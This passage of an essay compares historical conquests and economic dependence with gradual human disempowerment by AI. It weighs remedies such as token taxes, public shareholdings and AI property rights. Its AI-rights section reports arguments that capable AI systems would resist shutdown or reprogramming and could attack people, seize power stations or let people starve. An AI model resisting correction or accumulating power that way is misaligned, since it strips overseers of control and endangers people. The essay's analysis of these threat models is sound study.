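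Historians mostly object to the idea that a small force conquered an empire. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books and finds that they emphasize alliances over technology or disease. One of them, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war between Mesoamerican peoples, in which groups such as the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards for their own purposes. Another, by Alan Covey, notes that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. According to Kirkus Reviews, the historian Matthew Restall gives Indigenous leaders more credit than the Spaniards for conquering Tenochtitlan.

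The Spaniards' alliance with Indigenous peoples weakens the comparison with a tiny force that beats everyone by itself, but it fits Kokotajlo's account of gathering allies quite well. The Spaniards were the smallest partner in the alliance but ended up in charge, probably in part because they could keep bringing in people, horses and weapons from overseas while epidemics kept killing their allies. The Indigenous peoples were also divided, and many had more immediate enemies than the Spaniards.

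Control of resources played a smaller part in these conquests than in North America, but it was important at the end. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake. Its drinking water came through an aqueduct, and much of its food came by canoe. In 1521 Cortés and his allies broke the aqueduct, blocked the causeways and patrolled the lake with 13 small ships. After about two and a half months, hunger, thirst and disease had left the defenders too weak to hold the city. The attackers could cut off these supplies only because their army was large enough to surround the city.

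Spanish power was also still spreading long after the famous dates of the conquest. The conquerors relied on local lords and existing systems of tribute, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. In *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (Huber and Schwaller, 2025), a historian who studied documents in Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs and many of their neighbors, found little evidence that its speakers saw themselves as a conquered people. Allies who had helped the Spaniards could get better terms than other peoples, though they too became subjects. The Tlaxcalans, for example, kept some privileges for generations, and a delegation they sent to Spain in 1584 came home with a coat of arms from the king.

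### Why Siam and Japan stayed independent

Looking only at conquered peoples makes conquest seem inevitable. Kokotajlo denies choosing the examples unfairly. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, Kokotajlo predicted that there would be similar conquests around the same time, and soon found Afonso de Albuquerque. Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His case is useful evidence because disease didn't help him. But he took ports rather than whole empires, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed.

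Other invaders failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched inland in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four of them are known to have survived. In southern Chile, the Mapuche destroyed the main Spanish towns in their territory around 1600 and stayed independent until the 1880s. To find out how often dependence leads to conquest, we would also have to count the peoples who traded with a stronger power and kept their independence.

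The rulers of Siam, now Thailand, had seen Britain defeat China and take part of neighboring Burma. In 1855 King Mongkut signed a treaty with Britain that limited Siam's import duties to 3%, ended most royal trading monopolies and let British subjects answer to their own consul instead of Siamese courts. Other countries soon got similar terms. Siam came to rely heavily on rice exports, many of which went through the British ports of Singapore and Hong Kong. It couldn't set its own tariffs freely again until the 1920s.

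Siam's kings tried not to depend on any single foreign power. They hired advisers from several countries, including Belgium, Denmark and the United States, and their government took out no foreign loans until 1905. They also built railways and replaced many local rulers with salaried officials, which gave them firmer control of the country. By contrast, Egypt borrowed heavily from Europe and stopped paying its debts in 1876. Britain and France took charge of its finances, and Britain occupied it in 1882.

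Siam stayed independent partly through good policy and partly because of the rivalry between Britain and France. Britain held Burma to the west and France held Vietnam to the east, and each preferred an independent Siam to a border with the other. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up to Bangkok, and Siam gave up most of Laos. In 1896 Britain and France agreed not to send troops into the country's central river basin, but Siam later gave up western Cambodia to France and four Malay states to Britain. Siam could use the rivalry between the two empires as Jefferson had feared the tribes would use France.

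Japan began from a similar position. American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854, and later treaties limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. After a change of government in 1868, Japan built its own modern industry and army, and it borrowed abroad only twice before 1897. It ended the exemption in 1899 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. But by then it was an empire itself and had annexed Korea, so its success doesn't show that every country could have escaped in the same way.

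### How the cases compare

| People | What the stronger side controlled | How dependence arose | Was force needed? | Did they see it coming? | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choctaw | Trade goods and credit | Game ran short and debts grew | Not for the early sales, but threats drove the removal | Yes | Land farther west, most of which they later lost |
| Plains nations | Rations, after hunters had destroyed the bison | They lost their main source of food | Yes | They saw the herds shrink, but few expected them to vanish so fast | Small reservations |
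| Bengal | Trade privileges, then taxes | Rivals for the throne needed the Company's army | Yes | The nawab did, but his rivals thought they could use the Company | Most farmers stayed on the land, but paid heavy taxes |
| Aztecs | The capital's water and food | Enemies surrounded an island city | Yes | They distrusted the Spaniards, but let them into the capital | Many local lords and communities kept land |
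| Incas | The captive emperor, then labor and tribute | Officials obeyed orders from the captive | Yes | No | Many local lords and communities kept land |
| Siam | Trade and naval power | Exports grew under unequal treaties | France used it to take territory | Yes | Independence and its central lands |

None of the conquered peoples in the table lost their independence through trade alone. Even the Choctaw's early sales were made under the threat Jefferson described. Economic pressure made conquest easier by weakening people beforehand or by paying for the army. This history counts against the idea that a supplier could take over a society while someone else controlled the police and army. It offers less reassurance about a supplier that can also gain control of those forces, as the Company did when it used Indian taxes to recruit Indian soldiers.

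Seeing the danger often didn't help conquered peoples, because they couldn't act together. The nawab of Bengal attacked the East India Company in time, but his own bankers and generals had more to gain from joining it. The Tlaxcalans, who allied with the Spaniards, had good reasons to fight the Aztecs, whatever the Spaniards might do later. Siam's rulers had more success, partly because they could negotiate for the whole country. A newcomer therefore gains by dealing with local groups one at a time.

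What people kept depended largely on what the winners wanted from them. American settlers wanted Native Americans' land but had little use for their labor, so they pushed them off nearly all of it. The Company wanted taxes and the Spaniards wanted tribute and workers, so most farmers in Bengal, Mexico and Peru stayed where they were. During the Highland Clearances, landlords kept their coastal tenants for as long as they needed their labor. This supports the claim of Kulveit and colleagues that people are safer when those in power need their work, at least in the sense that they are less likely to lose their homes. They could still be treated cruelly, as in the 1570s, when Spanish officials began forcing about a seventh of the adult men in many Andean communities to leave home each year and work at the silver mines of Potosí.

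## What can stop or reverse the loss

Unbalanced relationships tend not to last, according to Emerson, because the stronger side uses its power and the weaker side looks for ways to reduce it. The theory allows exactly four. In the village with one good well:

- The households can want the water less, for instance by growing crops that survive on rain.
- They can find another source, such as a second well.
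- They can give the owner more reason to value them.
- They can take away the owner's alternatives by agreeing that nobody will work at harvest until the fee comes down.

Hardier crops and a second well reduce the well owner's power over the households. The households gain power of their own by being valued and by collectively refusing to work, but only if the owner wants something from them.

### Wanting it less

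In the late 1760s, American colonists protested new British duties by boycotting British goods. English exports to the thirteen colonies fell 38%, from about £2.16 million in 1768 to £1.34 million in 1769. Parliament repealed most of the duties in 1770 but kept the one on tea, and the boycott soon collapsed.

The colonists could manage without imported cloth for a while, and British merchants needed their business. People could similarly give up AI companions or entertainment, but not food or heating. A boycott also puts little pressure on a company that sells mainly to other automated companies.

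Emerson expected people to withdraw like this when the other three ways were closed to them, and thought it might help explain why oppressed groups often have low aspirations. Withdrawal can therefore free people from someone's power, but it is a poor kind of success because they have to settle for less.

### Finding other sources

Oil importers found other sources after producers nearly quadrupled the price in 1973 and 1974. France raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from about 8% in 1973 to about 75% in 1990, and oil companies developed fields in Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea. OPEC, the main organization of oil-producing countries, supplied about half of the world's oil in 1973 but less than a third by 1985, and the price roughly halved in 1986.

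This took more than a decade, so importers needed protection in the meantime. In 1974 a group of them founded the International Energy Agency, whose importing members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports.

Governments could require fallback capacity for AI in the same way. Suppose a port has to keep a team of planners who regularly run the cranes without AI, at a cost of $20 million a year. If this cuts the time to restore an alternative from 90 days to 10, a shutdown costs $100 million instead of $900 million. Stopping the system would then be justified by a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, where it would have taken a 9% chance without the planners. The rule would have to cover competing ports too, or the port that paid for planners would lose customers.

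Keeping a second supplier in business often costs less than keeping a workforce, and even a small second supplier can remove much of a dominant supplier's leverage. But neither measure gives people an income or stops others from outbidding them for land.

### Token taxes

If machines take over most work, people will need another source of income, and so will governments. Irwin and colleagues use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of the economy:

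(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. If ε is 1, the limit falls from 37.5% of the economy when workers receive 60% of income to about 9% when they receive 10%.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies bill customers by the token, and at a rate of 10%, a company would owe 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. The money would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving their data centers. Countries with no AI companies of their own would also get revenue.

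AI companies could under-report their tokens to lower their token tax, so the cloud companies that run the models would check the reported numbers against their own records. If that failed, the government could charge a standard rate for each type of model, or send auditors to inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues rate the tax as highly auditable, but concede that nobody has yet made the first two methods work. Auditors would therefore need inside access, which is hard to write into law because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Companies that run downloaded models on their own computers would avoid the tax unless governments tracked advanced chips.

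The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. Someone who subscribed to a chatbot would pay it, but a company that replaced its accountants with AI would not. The tax would therefore do little to slow job losses, and it would miss automated companies that trade mostly with each other. Irwin and colleagues design it for a period when people are still the main consumers, and set aside a later stage in which AI systems consume as well as produce.

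They also argue that a token tax would hold up better than a tax on computing. If a model needs only half as much computing to write the same website, it still produces the same number of tokens. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so if competition halves the price as costs fall, the revenue halves too, unless people buy more.

### Taxing or sharing the capital

A tax on capital would reach wealth that never appears in sales to consumers. Suppose again that a group of newcomers starts with 1% of all wealth and grows it at 25% a year, while everyone else's grows at 5%. The government taxes the newcomers' wealth and gives the money to everyone else, who save it. If the newcomers own a share s of all wealth, the yearly tax that stops their share from rising is

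(25% − 5%) × (1 − s)

| Year the tax starts | Newcomers' share of all wealth | Tax needed to keep it there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | 7% | 19% |
| 20 | 36% | 13% |
| 30 | 80% | 4% |
| 40 | 97% | 0.6% |

The required tax rate falls the longer the government waits, but only because there is less left to protect. If the tax starts in year 30, everyone else keeps a fifth of all wealth. Even then, the rate is well above the roughly 1% that Norway charges on large fortunes, and the government must collect it from the owners of the other four-fifths. The calculation assumes that the newcomers can't move their wealth abroad and that people don't spend what they receive.

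Public ownership would avoid a yearly fight over taxes. If the public owned 30% of the AI companies while they were small, it would still own 30% when they made up most of the economy, provided it reinvested its profits and the companies didn't dilute its shares. A government could buy these shares, or ask for them in return for land and electricity. It would have to do so while the companies were still cheap or still needed its help.

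People can lose such shares if the law lets them sell. In 1992 Russia began giving almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people were poor and sold theirs for a few dollars, and a small number of owners ended up with the most valuable companies. A state fund like Alaska's prevents this by keeping the shares itself, but people then depend on the state to pay them.

### Becoming more valuable to the stronger party

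Emerson's main example of becoming more valuable to a stronger party is giving it status, which requires little sacrifice. In 1636 Korea's court refused to recognize the ruler of the Qing dynasty as emperor, and he invaded that winter. The Korean king surrendered within weeks. Korea then sent regular tribute missions, and the Qing largely left Korea's kings to govern the country themselves for more than two centuries. Such flattery might work on a head of state or a company founder, but there is little reason to expect it to work on an AI system.

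People might instead stay valuable to AI systems as trading partners. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Under current law, an AI company can shut down or reprogram a system whose goals differ from its own, so a capable system has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game in which each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does.

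Courts can enforce ordinary contracts between humans and AI systems, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing power. If each trade earns both sides 3 points and an attack would earn 5,000, both do better by making 1,667 trades than by attacking. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model values future trades the same as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that dropping this assumption would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth more than 0.06% less than the one before, the total never reaches 5,000. A small but constant risk that machines will stop needing people has the same effect.

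Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade may not last. An AI system short of chips could gain by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. One short of energy would have a reason to seize the power stations and let people starve. Highly capable systems might end the energy shortage themselves, for instance by building fusion reactors.

Even a lasting peace might leave people with very little. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each could expect 40%. Both would prefer a settlement that gave them more than that. But if the AI side had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% from a war, and people could expect 4%. People might then have to accept a settlement that gave them only slightly more.

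The main objection to giving AI systems property rights is that it would speed up the accumulation of resources it is supposed to make safe. AI systems could spend their earnings on weapons, political influence or improving themselves until they had nothing to fear from a war. Salib and Goldstein take this seriously, but reply that systems capable of threatening people would almost certainly attack if they had no rights. Systems with property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish them. Salib and Goldstein would deny them any right to copy or improve themselves freely and ban them from buying weapons or political influence.

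This reply is persuasive only if such systems would otherwise attack. If developers can make AI systems obey reliably, giving them property rights would needlessly create independent owners, and people would lose wealth to them through value leakage. The bans would also depend on governments that AI wealth hadn't already influenced.

Guive Assadi's argument in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) doesn't require AI systems to want to employ people. *The case for AI property rights* argues that if AI systems own property under the same laws as people, they will have a reason to leave those laws alone, since attacking people's property could set a precedent for attacking AI systems' property. That may be so, but the United States protected settlers' property while it took Native Americans' land, and most settlers didn't see this as a threat to themselves.

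Other proposals differ on how much control people should keep. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts could weigh an AI system's rights against public safety and still allow people to shut it down. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems permanent ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they need to exist. People would then be giving up one of their main means of controlling AI systems. Even if property rights kept the peace, the result could be what *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people's share of wealth and decisions falls without violence.

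### Combining to take away the alternatives

Trade unions are the usual example of weaker parties combining. In December 1936, workers occupied General Motors factories in Flint, Michigan, including one of only two that held the dies for most of the company's new car bodies. General Motors had been making about 50,000 cars a week but made only 125 in the first week of February. Michigan's governor refused to use soldiers to remove the strikers, and the company recognized their union after 44 days. The union grew from 30,000 members to 500,000 within a year.

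About 5,500 workers at Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers went on strike in January 1986. Murdoch had secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in London, where computers replaced much of the printers' work and members of a different union did most of the rest. Although the printers were united, the newspapers kept appearing without them, and the strike collapsed after about a year. Full automation would let nearly every employer keep operating through a strike.

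Oil-producing countries won more because machines could not replace their oil. Iran acted alone when it nationalized its British-run oil industry in 1951, and the large oil companies boycotted its oil and pumped more elsewhere. Iran's output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952, and in 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister. By the early 1970s, demand had grown so much that the companies had little spare oil, and the producers had organized through OPEC. In 1970 Libya started by pressing Occidental, which got nearly all its foreign oil there. Occidental agreed to pay more, and the larger companies soon followed. Within a decade, governments had taken over most of the big foreign concessions in the Middle East.

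These cases suggest that people who own something the machine economy needs, such as land, power stations or chip factories, could bargain as the oil producers did, but people who can withhold only their work would be more like the printers.

Millidge proposes keeping AI systems from becoming an alternative to people by making sure that no population of them can copy itself, trade and support itself. AI agents could still do limited tasks on human instructions. AI systems would then still need people, and any wealth that existing owners failed to capture would go to other people. However, the proposal wouldn't protect wages or stop a few owners from dominating everyone else. It would also rule out much of what Salib and Goldstein propose, since an AI system that can earn and own property is close to being able to support itself.

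### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment includes feedback that makes the loss worse but leaves out feedback that slows it, as when layoffs lead to protests and protests lead to new laws. Jedlička expects people who make their living from AI to organize in its defense, and people who lose their jobs or freedom to organize against it. Many of those who lose out will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers. People may also change the course of AI by reacting early to what they expect it to do.

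In 2023, about 11,500 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI, but at that time the studios still needed writers.

Earlier revolts against machines had mixed results. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the machines stayed in use. After farm workers destroyed threshing machines in 1830, Britain hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia, but many farmers were slow to bring the machines back. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people might gradually lose power for a long time before any revolt began.

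Kulveit and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism in January 2025. Resistance depends on politics and culture, which AI companies can pay to influence, and on protests, which AI surveillance could stop early. They discuss countermeasures, including taxes and limits on AI ownership, but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it prevents.

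One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public opinion. But the industry eventually lost much of that fight. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and little more than 10% have in recent years. Jedlička therefore seems right that people can respond even when a rich industry opposes them. But tobacco companies only delayed the response, and their opponents kept their jobs and votes throughout. If AI companies could delay a response for as long, people might lose most of their leverage before it came.

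### Acting early and acting alone

People currently have plenty of leverage. *Give AIs a stake in the future* points out that humans own the computing power and capital, and that the first AGI systems will still struggle with physical work. Strikes work only while employers need workers, and new taxes, public shareholdings and bans require a government that still answers to voters. Shares and fallback capacity can keep protecting people after their work has lost its value, but someone must still enforce their ownership of the shares and pay to maintain the fallback capacity.

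Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass token taxes early, but suggest that the taxes might take effect only once AI profits reach transformative levels, to protect innovation. Companies with profits that large could spend heavily to get the law repealed before they had paid any of the tax.

A country that acts alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up part of AI's economic benefits to protect their people, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least power. If a country's economy grows two percentage points a year more slowly than its rival's, its size relative to the rival's halves in about 35 years. If the gap is ten points, it halves in about seven.

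Other countries may also retaliate. In June 2025, Canada was about to start collecting a 3% tax on large digital companies when the United States broke off trade talks over it. Canada dropped the tax two days later. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition would be harder to intimidate, and note that the European Union introduced its data protection law despite American opposition.

Some measures work better than others when a country acts alone. A token tax depends on where the customer is, so a country can charge it wherever the AI company is based, if the country can withstand pressure to drop the tax. A tax on capital gives companies a reason to leave. A ban on self-supporting AI populations would need almost every country to enforce it, because AI systems that could copy themselves could spread from any country that didn't.
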